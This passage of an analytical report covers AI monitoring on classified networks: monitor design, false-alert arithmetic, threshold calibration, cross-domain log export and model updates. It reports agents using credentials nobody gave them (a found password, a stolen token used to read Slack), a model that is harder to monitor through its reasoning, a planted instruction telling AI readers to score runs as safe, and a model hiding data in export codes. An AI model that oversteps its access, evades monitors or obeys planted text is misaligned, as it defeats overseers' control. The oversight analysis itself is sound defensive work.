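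Probes need the least computing power of any monitor, but they may be the hardest for an agency to maintain by itself. To build one, engineers need to run labelled examples through the exact model it will monitor, and OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Agency staff can change a language model monitor by rewriting its instructions, without asking anyone outside the network. It would be sensible for the developer to deliver a probe with each model version and for the agency to run a language model as the second stage, using instructions its staff write.

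### Why a weaker monitor may be preferable

Another copy of the main model could serve as the second stage because the model is already on the network and can follow the material, but the copy would probably share the original's faults. If training left the model inclined to treat any password it finds as acceptable to use, the copy may not flag an agent that does so. A capable model may also evade a monitor, and the agency would have little reason to expect a copy of that model to report the evasion.

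A trusted monitor is a model that its operators have good reason to believe will report honestly. An older, smaller model is easier to trust because it is less able to carry out a complicated deception and people have had longer to find its faults. It also needs less hardware. OpenAI used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor in its tests of Astra, although it didn't give trust as the reason.

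A weaker monitor may misinterpret its input. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper model than Flash, missed 55% of the harmful requests in very long inputs, while Flash missed 6%. But greater capability doesn't reduce every kind of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, missed more short attacks than Flash did (16% against 8.6%) but wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions.

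A small monitor on the enclave could detect that an agent used a password the analyst never mentioned. It would be much less likely to detect that a report on a foreign navy left out the two sources that contradicted its conclusion. The agency could run both a trusted monitor and a copy of the main model, and raise an alert if either one flags a run. A faulty copy could then add false alerts but couldn't suppress a real one. However, real cases are so rare that reviewers already spend most of their time on false alerts.

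### Two real cases in 200,000 requests

Suppose that 2 of the enclave's 200,000 daily requests are worth investigating. A monitor that detects 90% of such requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% would also raise about 200 false alarms a day.

Real alerts: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
False alerts: 199,998 × 0.001 ≈ 200
Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 / 201.8 ≈ 0.9%

Reviewers would close about 111 false alerts for every real one. At 10 minutes each, the alerts would take about 34 hours a day to review, more than four people could do in eight-hour shifts without breaks. After a few weeks, some reviewers would probably start closing alerts without investigating them.

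Better detection hardly changes the workload, since a monitor that caught every real case would add only 0.2 alerts a day. Halving the false-positive rate would save about 17 hours. Adding a second stage, in which a slower and more careful monitor rereads what the first one flags, can cut false alerts much further. The rates in this table are invented, except for the 5.5% of requests that the third set-up sends on, which is the same share as in Anthropic's newest system.

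| Set-up | Real cases caught per day | False alerts per day | Reviewer-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 1.8 | 200 | 34 |
| A second stage rereads the 202 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and clears 95% of the false ones | 1.6 | 10 | 2 |
| A looser first stage sends on 11,000 requests, including 98% of the real cases; the second keeps 95% of those and flags 0.5% of the harmless requests | 1.9 | 55 | 9.5 |

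The second set-up saves nearly all the labour but catches fewer real cases, because each stage misses some. The third lets the first stage raise more false alarms so that it misses fewer real cases. It catches slightly more than the single monitor and takes less than a third of the reviewing time, but the second monitor has to read 11,000 requests a day.

These savings depend on the two stages making different mistakes. If the second monitor flags the same harmless questions about air defences as the first, it will clear few of them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those of two separate classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked best as a pair.

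The full system ran in the background on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. It used about 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous classifiers. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. At that rate, the enclave would get 100 alerts a day. But that system checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while a monitor on the enclave would also have to check for improper surveillance and for agents that exceed their instructions. Each added category would bring more false alerts.

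### Calibrating the monitor on classified work

A false-positive rate applies only to the mix of requests on which it was measured. In several tests, Cunningham's team set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of public chatbot conversations. An intelligence analyst's requests are very different from those in WildChat, so the same threshold could produce a very different rate on a Secret network.

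Developers' own tests show that the difference can be large. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested an earlier classifier on harmless chemistry questions, both basic and expert. Kramár's team compared ordinary requests with harmless questions about computer security.

| Monitor | Ordinary or basic requests wrongly flagged | Specialist requests wrongly flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
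| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 1.5% | 26% | *Constitutional Classifiers* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 14% | Kramár and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions | 0.2% | 6.7% | Kramár and colleagues |
| Google's preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | Kramár and colleagues |

If one in ten requests on the enclave resembled those security questions, Flash would wrongly flag about 2,800 of them, plus 540 of the other 180,000. Reviewing these flags would take 560 hours a day, the work of 70 people. This estimate is pessimistic because the security questions in Google's test were meant to look like attacks. Anthropic also found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on the expert chemistry questions. But in a unit that conducts offensive cyber operations, more than one in ten requests might well resemble the security questions.

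The developer won't see these mistakes, so the agency has to do the tuning or give the developer something else to work with.

**Locally labelled samples.** The agency can start by running the monitor for a few weeks without acting on its scores. Real cases are so rare that nearly everything the monitor flags is a false alarm. The share of requests above the threshold is therefore a good estimate of the false-positive rate, even before anyone has read a prompt. The agency can then raise the threshold until reviewers can handle the number of alerts. At 10 minutes per alert, four people reviewing for eight hours each can handle 192 alerts a day, or just under 0.1% of requests.

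Setting the threshold this way doesn't show how many real cases the monitor misses. Random sampling won't show this either, because a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only 0.1 real cases on average. Reviewers learn more from labelling requests that score just below the threshold, and the agency can plant test events to measure detection. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends using stored logs to find the kinds of cases a classifier misses. When a better monitor becomes available, the agency can run it over last year's log to find cases the old one missed.

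People who know the work need to do the labeling, since a generalist might mark a routine targeting request as misuse. A classifier retrained on classified prompts might keep traces of them, so the agency would probably have to treat it as classified and couldn't send it back to the developer.

**Unclassified stand-in data.** The developer can help without seeing a real prompt if the agency invents prompts that pose the same difficulty. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, used invented prompts to help Anthropic detect conversations about weapons development. After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern such work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The agency had to keep some information classified and the company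 had to protect its users' data, so they tested a classifier for these conversations on invented prompts. It detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries with no false positives, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*.

Zero false positives is limited evidence because the test was small, with just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all labels were correct. If there were only two labels, those figures imply that about 80 of the prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of clearing all 80. On the enclave, a 4% rate would produce 8,000 false alerts a day. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company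 later ran the classifier on live traffic and that early data suggested it worked well. To show a false-positive rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, an agency would need the classifier to clear about 3,000 harmless stand-in prompts without a mistake.

**Thresholds for each mission.** A cyber unit routinely handles attack code, while a logistics office has little reason to ask for any. With a single alert threshold, the cyber unit would produce most of the alerts, and a strange request from the logistics office could get lost among them. Separate thresholds allow for this difference. Operators can also give a language-model monitor a short description of each unit's duties.

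Someone should write down the trade-off behind each threshold. Suppose that lowering the enclave's threshold raised detection from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Every ten working days, the monitor would catch one more case but raise about 8,000 more false alerts, which would take more than 1,300 hours to review. That much review wouldn't be justified for minor misuse, but it might be for a leak that could expose an agent in a foreign government. Misuse is also easiest to miss in a unit with a lenient threshold, so the unit's own commander shouldn't set it.

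### Agents and their reasoning text

Agents can greatly increase the number of false alerts. If each of the 200,000 daily requests sets off 20 calls to the model and the monitor scores every call separately, a 0.1% false-positive rate produces 4,000 false alerts a day. The monitor should instead score each run as a whole, which it can do only if the records include a run identifier. Some requests reach Astra without a lasting conversation identifier, and for those OpenAI's monitor can raise an alert but can't connect the steps or pause the agent automatically.

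OpenAI has published one large test of such a monitor. Astra redid the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using simulated tools, and the monitor graded the results. It flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the Astra runs, a user asked for an investigation of duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The agent in the shipping example did something similar. The monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

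At the same rate, the enclave would get about 125 serious alerts a day, or 21 hours of work. The monitor also gave low-severity flags to 13.6% of the tasks, which would be 27,000 a day on the enclave. Nobody could read those individually, but a sudden rise in their number after an update would be worth investigating.

These rates may not carry over to an isolated network. The tasks were software work at one company, and in nearly 10% of the runs Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. The count of 34 came from the monitor itself, so it may include false alarms and leave out anything the monitor missed.

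Many of these monitors rely on the model's reasoning text, which is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only the reasoning performed worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also generally performed worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions performed better.

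Much of the decline came from Astra's reasoning being often short and sometimes almost empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length. Astra can also control what it writes far better than Sol can. In texts of around 1,000 tokens, it followed users' instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Those are fair points, but the reasoning also revealed less in tests without that instruction. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that reuses the same layers of the model several times and could let it do more of its working without writing it down. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design didn't cause the change in control. Outside experts are more worried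 that other companies will take the technique further until no one can follow a model's reasoning, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, has called for an industry-wide standard.

This finding is more likely to carry over to a classified network than the error rates are, because it concerns the model and not the people using it. An agency that switches to a new model could find that the same monitor misses more. It should run the same test cases on both models before switching, and base its alerts mainly on actions. OpenAI's tests suggest that actions alone are enough to catch many kinds of severe harm, such as highly destructive commands. But actions are a poor way to tell whether a model did a bad job deliberately or by mistake. If an agent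 leaves two contradictory sources out of a report on a foreign navy, its tool calls may show that it opened both files but not why it left them out.

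## Moving logs and alerts between security domains

If a monitor starts missing more cases after an update, the developer is probably best placed to fix it, but the scores that show the problem are on the classified network. Someone has to move those scores, or a reduced version of them, to another security domain. Agencies also need to move data between domains when no developer is involved, for example when a central team on a Top Secret network wants the alerts from several Secret networks.

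### Why direction matters

Sending a log up to a more classified network discloses little, because people there generally have clearance for lower material. The main risk is that the log carries something harmful in. Log entries include text from documents, some of which an attacker may have written. A badly formed entry could exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Ordinary text can also do harm if an attacker plants a document with an instruction for any AI reading it to score the run as safe. A language-model monitor that reviews the log on the higher network would read that instruction too. A virus scanner wouldn't stop the instruction, because it contains no malicious code.

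Sending a log down to a less classified network risks disclosing secrets. Disclosure is harder to undo than letting in a malicious file, because an agency can usually disconnect and clean the affected machine but can't retrieve a secret that someone has copied. Downward transfer also matters most for outside oversight, since developers do most of their work on unclassified networks.

### Diodes, guards and human review

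A data diode is hardware that lets data flow one way only. A common design has a light transmitter on the sending side, a receiver on the other, and no fibre running back. The sender therefore never gets the confirmation of receipt that ordinary file transfers rely on. The software can send each record more than once to reduce losses, and number the records so that the receiver can detect gaps. Someone then has to phone the sending side to request any missing records.

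A data diode lets data flow in only one direction, but it doesn't check what the data contains. A diode from a Secret network up to a Top Secret one prevents Top Secret data from coming back along the same path. A diode in the other direction stops attackers on the Secret network from reaching in through it, but it would let out a list of agents' names as easily as a count of login failures.

The guard is the part of a cross-domain solution that inspects the content. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, Adam (2023) compared these solutions with firewalls. A firewall connects networks at the same security level and blocks some of the traffic that would normally pass between them. A cross-domain solution connects networks at different levels, where traffic is normally blocked, and lets through only a few services, such as email or file transfer. It filters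 what they carry and can change the data's classification label.

Some products combine a guard with a diode. In *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance*, Nexor, a supplier to the British military, lists exporting security logs from classified networks as a use for its own product. This is a vendor's claim about ordinary security logs, but it suggests that sending logs to less classified networks isn't a new idea.

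Some files are too complicated for a guard to judge, so a person has to open them and decide whether they may cross. DoD Instruction 8540.01, the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), calls this "reliable human review" and requires it where a product's limitations make it necessary. DoD components must train the people who send information and keep enough records to trace each transfer to its originator.

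### One log record on its way down

Suppose the enclave sends the developer a short unclassified record of each alert. It is safer for the export program to start with an empty record and copy in only the permitted fields than to copy the whole log entry and delete the sensitive parts. That way, if a software update later adds a field to the log that nobody has reviewed, the new field won't be exported.

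| Field | On the classified network | In the export record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Tuesday, 10.44 p.m. | Month only |
| Model version | Exact version | Exact version, from an approved list |
| What happened | Tool calls and the duty officer's notes | Code 7 of 12: used a credential nobody issued to it |
| Risk score | 0.97 | Band 10 of 10 |
| Action taken | Full case file | Code 2 of 4: paused the run |
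| User, prompt, documents, answer | Full text | Absent |

The guard first checks each record's format. For example, the month must be a real month and the category a whole number from 1 to 12. A record fails if it has an extra field or if its category field contains "7, see port report". The guard can then write a new record from the checked values, which leaves behind anything hidden in the original file.

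Next it applies filters, which might search for code words and classification markings or hold the batch if the enclave produces far more records than usual. Because the fields are so narrow, there is little left for the filters to catch.

A reviewer then compares the export record with the original and signs it digitally so that the guard can detect any change made after the review. The reviewer should probably check every record for the first few weeks. After that, the authorizing official might accept checks on a sample, since the format leaves little room for error.

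Finally, the guard relabels the record from Secret to Unclassified, sends it through the diode and logs the approver's name, while the original entry stays on the source network.

### The American rules and their owners

The Pentagon's chief information officer is responsible for Instruction 8540.01. *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of such instructions, still gives the May 2015 text with its August 2017 change as the current version. That version assigns duties to an office that the National Security Agency's (NSA's) cross-domain office formally replaced in 2019.

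Under it, the authorizing official gives permission to run the equipment, and a department-wide risk committee, or a group acting on its behalf, separately gives permission to connect the two domains. Even with both permissions, the official responsible for the information still decides whether a given record is unclassified. The Director of National Intelligence's rules also apply to networks that carry Top Secret compartmented intelligence.

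Several provisions would affect an agency that wants to send monitoring data down:

- The flow has to meet "essential mission requirements". An agency would have to argue that helping a developer fix its model is essential to the mission. This should be easy if the model is refusing urgent requests, but harder for routine statistics.
- The agency must use an existing shared transfer service if one meets the need. Joining one takes no further approval if the service's settings don't change, so it makes sense to design the export record around a format that a service already accepts.
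- Data can't drop through several levels without an isolated device that enforces the rules at each step. A record going from Top Secret to Secret to unclassified therefore needs a check at both borders. The instruction recommends considering a different product at each.
- For an urgent, mission-critical need, officials can grant interim approval within 24 to 48 hours.

Adam estimated that an agency that can't use or adapt an existing product needs at least two to five years and millions of dollars to build a new one.

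The other route is to carry the data by hand. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, lists both diodes and "sneakernet", or walking a disk over, as ways to move data between domains. The authorizing official must approve the use of removable media or delegate that approval to someone of at least a colonel's rank, and only designated staff can make the transfer. For a single two-page report, a disk may be quicker than setting up a guard.

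NSA's office sets the technical requirements, called Raise the Bar, and oversees product testing. President Biden confirmed its role in *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022), which also requires agencies to secure their cross-domain solutions, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The latest version of Raise the Bar named in public documents is 4.1, from July 2022. A later edition of Adam's briefing, hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, cites the same version. But Adam wrote that the office updates the requirements every year, so a newer version probably exists. Outsiders can't check, because the office keeps its library on restricted government sites, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*.

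Britain is more open about its standard. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published 13 principles, each describing protection against a particular type of attack. The NCSC's newer guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), warns against treating cross domain security as simply putting one appliance between two networks. This applies to AI logs too, because much of the protection in the shipping record came from the choice of fields, before the guard received anything.

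No public rule in either country appears to deal with AI logs specifically.

### Why prompts are harder to release than codes

The export record has 12 categories, 10 score bands and 4 actions, which makes 480 combinations. A reviewer could read all of them before the first record leaves and decide whether any would reveal sensitive information. A reviewer couldn't do the same for 500-character prompts. There are roughly 10⁹⁸⁹ strings of ordinary keyboard characters of that length, and although nearly all are gibberish, the sensible ones are still too numerous to approve in advance.

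Word filters help only a little. The prompt "Will the usual tanker be there before the exercise starts?" contains no code word or classification marking, yet it reveals that someone is watching a port, that a particular ship calls there regularly, and that an exercise is coming. Redacting "tanker" and "exercise" would still leave a question about timing. A filter strict enough to block this prompt would also block almost everything else the enclave's analysts write.

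Human review is slow and requires knowledge that few people have. The reviewer has to know which facts are secret in each subject the text covers, and one agent run may draw on several compartments. If the full record of a run is 30,000 words, reading it once at 200 words a minute takes two and a half hours. At 200 alerts a day, reviewers would need 500 hours of reading time each day.

But codes cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. If an agent starts doing something new, the duty officer will choose "other", and the developer will learn almost nothing about the failure it most needs to understand. An agency that releases only codes should expect to add an occasional written report.

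### What could go down, from easiest to hardest

| Data | What the developer or overseer learns | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| System-health signal | Whether the monitor is running | Outages, and surges in activity if the timing varies |
| Daily counts | How much people use the model and how often the monitor flags something | Operations that change the totals; rare events |
| Score distributions | Whether scores shifted after an update | The same, in finer detail |
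| Hash-chain commitment | Later, whether anyone has altered the log | Data disguised as a fingerprint |
| Sanitised incident summary | How the model failed | Facts that are harmless alone but not together |
| Full transcript | Nearly everything about the run | Nearly everything about the run |

A health signal can be a single yes or no. Even that would have been enough for Anthropic to know whether Claude Gov's safeguard was still recording scores. But the timing of messages can leak information. If the enclave sends a message whenever an alert occurs, anyone who can observe the traffic learns when something happened, even if they can't read the message. A burst at 3 a.m. on a Sunday could suggest that an operation has begun. Sending one fixed-length message at 6 a.m. every day prevents this but delays alerts by up to a day.

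Daily counts would show a developer that alerts had risen from 200 to 600 after an update. Totals for the whole enclave reveal little, but counts for small categories are risky. Suppose the enclave reports 200 alerts, of which 120 concern computer attacks, 50 concern surveillance and 27 concern agents exceeding their instructions, and it gives the count for weapons of mass destruction only as "fewer than 10". Anyone can subtract the other three counts from the total to find that the hidden count is 3. To prevent this, the enclave would have to hide a second category or the total as well.

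Adding random noise to the counts is a well-studied alternative, and the amount can be chosen to make it hard to tell whether the data includes any one person's request. But an agency also wants to hide operations, each of which might add 300 requests in a week. Giving 300 requests the same protection as one takes about 300 times as much noise. An error of a few hundred hardly matters in a total of 200,000 requests, but it would make a count of 200 alerts useless.

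Score distributions are more helpful to a developer trying to improve a classifier, who can use them to estimate the false-positive rate on classified work. However, a shift in the scores may mean that the monitor has got worse or that the analysts have started a new kind of work. Separate figures for each mission would help to distinguish these explanations, but they bring back the problem of small counts. Splitting 200 alerts among 12 categories and five missions gives 60 cells with an average of just over three alerts each.

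The hash-chain commitment is the latest fingerprint of the log, which lets someone check later that nobody has rewritten the earlier records. The developer learns nothing from it about how the model behaves. The commitment is most useful to an overseer who expects to see the log one day or can send a cleared auditor to check it.

A fingerprint is short and has a fixed format, but a reviewer can't check it by reading it, as they could a table of scores. Sixty-four random-looking characters could be the log's fingerprint or an encryption key that a spy wants to get out, since a common type of key is exactly that long. The reviewer therefore needs a separate machine that recalculates the fingerprint from the log.

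Even a genuine fingerprint can carry a little hidden data. Someone who can add log entries could reword a harmless entry until the fingerprint starts with the characters they want. About a million attempts would be enough to choose the first five characters. This trick doesn't work if the separate machine adds an unpredictable random number and calculates the final fingerprint itself. The random number also prevents outsiders from using the fingerprint to test guesses about the contents of a short, predictable log.

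A spy, or a misbehaving model that had learned to influence its own scores, could also hide data in the category, band and action codes. These codes have 480 combinations, so each record can carry about 9 bits. If the enclave exported a record for each of its 200,000 daily requests, the records could carry up to about 220 KB a day, as much text as a short book. Records of 200 alerts could carry only about 220 bytes, or a couple of sentences, and a daily table of ten counts could carry at most 22 bytes. Real leaks would be much smaller than these limits, but the comparison is a good reason to release totals instead of individual records where totals are enough.

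A person needs to judge the meaning of sanitised summaries and transcripts. The reviewer will nearly always decide that a transcript can't go to an unclassified network, but it could go to a more classified one or to a cleared reader at the same level.

Reviewers also need to consider what they have already released. An adversary with a year of daily request counts for a mission can learn what is normal for each day of the week and easily spot an unusual day, even though a single count reveals little. Someone should periodically review the whole series as an outsider would see it.

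### Turning the shipping incident into an unclassified report

If the agency decides to tell the developer about the shipping run, the developer needs a set-up in which the model does the same thing again, but doesn't need to know which port the analyst was studying.

The team first disables the password and searches for others like it, so that the report won't describe a weakness that is still open. The team then moves the task to an invented setting. The port becomes a furniture warehouse, and the intelligence reports become 60 made-up documents about deliveries. The order of events stays the same: the agent is refused access to a folder, finds a password in a script, logs in, and opens files it had no permission to open.

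The team runs this version inside the enclave, on the same model, before anything leaves. Suppose the first attempt fails. The agent never uses the password in 200 runs with a short, generic system prompt. The team then restores one instruction from the contractor's real prompt, which tells the agent to finish every report without asking the user questions. The agent now uses the password in 6 of 200 runs. The instruction seems to matter, and the team could easily have cut it as irrelevant.

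The unclassified report might read:

> Between July and September, an agent was compiling a report from a set of documents when the file server denied it access to a folder. The agent found a password in an old script, used it to log in and opened files in that folder. We found no sign that the user asked for this. The attached test set contains 60 invented documents, a locked folder, a script with a password, and the agent's instructions. In our tests, the agent used the password in 6 of 200 runs. The model version is on the attached sheet.

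At a 3% failure rate, a developer who runs the test 20 times has a better than even chance of seeing no failures and might close the case. The developer would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

| Detail | In the unclassified report | What the developer can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping at a named foreign port | Deliveries to a warehouse | Whether a military subject makes the behaviour more likely |
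| Tuesday, 10.40 p.m. | July to September | Whether an outage or a change that day contributed |
| Contractor's full system prompt | One instruction kept, the rest rewritten | Whether other wording also contributed |
| The original documents | Invented ones | Whether text in one of them redirected the agent |
| 12 compartmented files | "Files" | How much the agent read |
| The agent's reasoning text | Left out | What the agent wrote before it used the password |

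Losing the original documents could mislead the developer most. If an attacker had planted an instruction in one of them, the warehouse version would lack it and might never reproduce the fault, so the developer might wrongly report that the model was sound. Running the test inside the enclave first reduces this risk, because the team can restore the original documents one at a time and see whether the fault returns.

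The report still reveals that the agency runs this model with access to files, and that someone there left a password in a script. A reviewer could reasonably accept this disclosure if the agency's use of the model is already public, but not if the contract is secret.

### Bringing cleared people to the data

The agency could instead invite one of the developer's cleared engineers to examine the original run. The engineer could read its system prompt, test its documents for planted text, and try a dozen explanations in an afternoon. With a written report, the developer would have to send each new question back to the agency, and each answer would need another release review.

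The disadvantage is that few engineers will have both a clearance and access to the compartment that holds the 12 files. The engineer's notes and any training examples based on the run also still need review before release. Back at the office, the engineer may be able to tell colleagues to work on how the model handles passwords, but not explain why.

Access solutions can reduce some of the travel within government. As Adam describes it, an access solution lets someone at a terminal on a higher network use a computer on a lower one. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down and a picture of the screen comes up, but no files cross. An inspector general's staff could use a Top Secret terminal to read the logs of several Secret enclaves. An access solution doesn't help a developer on an unclassified network, who would need to view a higher network from a lower one.

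A report based on the warehouse test is enough if the fault still occurs in the changed setting, and it lets the developer's whole team work on the problem. A visit is worth the trouble if the team can't reproduce the fault with invented material or can't describe it without revealing secret information.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

In a memo dated 5 October 2026, Pentagon Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot to test whether AI can help decide what is classified. The Air Force secretary has 180 days, until early April 2027, to deploy a small version of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security will oversee the pilot, according to ExecutiveGov. If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original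 classification decisions, which first make a piece of information classified.

The stated aims are to fix outdated procedures, reduce incorrect classification and release important information sooner. ACME might also help release AI logs, but neither ExecutiveGov nor Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, mentions such logs.

The person reviewing a sanitised report has to find out whether, say, the agency's interest in a port is secret, and that may mean searching several outdated guides. A reliable digital reference would help modestly by making that search quicker. A more ambitious tool could mark the sensitive paragraphs in a transcript and suggest a label for each.

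The more ambitious use would need very high accuracy. If a transcript contained 100 secret paragraphs and the tool recognised each with 99.9% reliability, it would still miss at least one paragraph in about 10% of such transcripts, assuming its errors were independent. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that AI could help with mislabelling but could also misclassify information faster than people do. Faster declassification could also make it easier for an adversary to piece together a secret from separate releases, which a tool that judges one paragraph at a time wouldn't detect.

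The Pentagon didn't immediately say which AI models the pilot would use. If ACME ever reviewed AI logs, it might run on the same model that had produced them, and a fault in that model could affect both the logged run and the decision to release the log. An agency could therefore start by letting the tool withhold text but not release it. If the tool withheld text by mistake, the developer would lose some detail, but a person would still have to approve everything that left the network.

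## Getting model and monitor updates into an isolated network

Suppose the developer reproduces the fault with the warehouse test from the agency's unclassified report, then trains a new version of the model that no longer uses passwords it finds. The enclave's agents will keep using found passwords until that version is running inside the enclave. The developer could switch versions on a public service the same day, but this version has to cross into the classified network, pass the agency's tests and get an official's approval. The enclave's monitor also has to work on the new version.

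### From the developer's build to live use

No agency appears to have published its procedure for installing a frontier model on a classified network. The steps in the table follow ordinary practice for software on isolated networks.

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Developer | The package lacks a file that the software normally downloads |
| Hashing and signing | Developer | A thief with the signing key signs a false package |
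| Malware scanning | Agency's transfer staff, on a separate machine | The scanner is out of date or can't read the file format |
| Transfer | Transfer staff or a courier | Files arrive damaged, or someone swaps a disk |
| Staging | Cloud provider or prime contractor | The test system differs from the live one |
| Testing | Cloud provider and agency | The tests miss rare faults |
| Approval | Authorizing official or deputy | The official doesn't learn what changed |
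| Switch-over | Cloud provider or prime contractor | The monitor or the tools are still set up for the old model |
| Rollback | Duty officer requests it; the provider carries it out | Someone has deleted the old version or its monitor |

The package holds the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and a manifest that lists every file with its version and fingerprint. Before sending the package, the developer should install all of it on one of its own disconnected machines. Otherwise the agency may be the first to discover that the software tries to download a missing component at startup.

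The developer then signs the manifest with a secret key. The agency checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. If someone changes one number in the weights, that file's fingerprint no longer matches the manifest. If they also edit the manifest to match, the signature check fails. The agency needs to get the public key by a separate route, because an attacker who could replace the package could also replace a key that came with it.

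Isolation makes two attacks on this system easier. If someone steals the developer's signing key, the developer can revoke it online, but machines inside the enclave will keep accepting it until someone carries in the revocation notice. An old version's signature also stays valid, so an attacker could reinstall a model with a known fault. The enclave should keep its own list of permitted versions.

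A malware scan helps check the software in the package but shows little about the model. Files in some weight formats can run code when opened, so the agency should accept only formats that store plain numbers. Even then, a scan can't show how the model will behave. A cross-domain guard can't either, because there is no rule for what a safe weight looks like.

Model size is a manageable obstacle. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 1 TB. A one-gigabit-per-second diode could transfer it in a little over two hours, and transfer staff could resend any damaged file.

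The provider installs the package on a staging system, a copy of the live system that no analyst uses. The team can rerun the warehouse test there, in which the old version used the password in 6 of 200 runs. If the new version never uses it in 200 runs, the training almost certainly had an effect, because a version with the old 3% rate would get that result about once in 440 tries. But a version that still failed in 1% of runs would pass the test about 13% of the time.

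The team also has to test the applications that use the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. Its developers had to ensure that users have the clearance and need-to-know for the files they reach. If an application relies on the model to withhold a file, any new model could fail to do so. It is safer for the file server to enforce access rules.

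The provider can start the switch-over with 5% of users. On the hypothetical enclave, that is 1,000 people and 10,000 requests a day, so a fault in 1% of requests would appear about 100 times on the first day. A fault that occurs once in 200,000 requests would take an average of 20 working days to appear.

If the new model fails, the provider can roll back to the old one, whose weights are easy to keep on disk. Reloading them interrupts service unless the enclave has enough hardware to keep both versions running. Rolling back also reintroduces the password fault, so the duty officer may need to withdraw some of the agents' tools temporarily.

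### The delivery to Los Alamos

The best-documented delivery of a frontier model's weights to a government computer was at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025 the laboratory announced a plan to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* named Microsoft as a partner in the deployment, which the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share. By 28 August Venado had moved to the classified network and was running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

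In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026. The laboratory's August account doesn't describe how the weights arrived.

Locks and guards make it harder to swap the disks in transit or steal the weights, which are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets. They don't protect against someone who altered the files before the disks went into the briefcases. A signature check would detect changes made at any point after the developer built the files. Vox doesn't mention such a check, though the laboratory may well have done one.

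Vox also reports that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and that Venado moved to the secure network in August. The laboratory says only that the move took place "earlier this year". If Vox has the order right, the briefcases went to a machine that wasn't yet on the classified network, and the laboratory then moved the machine with the model already on it. This avoids a transfer between security domains, but it works only once, because every later version has to enter a classified network. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI appears to have described how that happens.

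The o3 weights reached Los Alamos within about six weeks of OpenAI's public release of the model in April 2025. Demand there was overwhelming. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". The later move to the secure network cut off several research projects. An agency that replaces a model should expect similar dependence and give users of the old version notice.

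### Every new Claude replaces the last one

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning it can't degrade or change on its own. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then repeat their tests on the new model before approving it for operational use.

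These findings answer one of the worries in Emil Michael's memo, which was that Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic has no way to introduce data into a model that is already on the network. (The model's answers can still become outdated as the world changes.)

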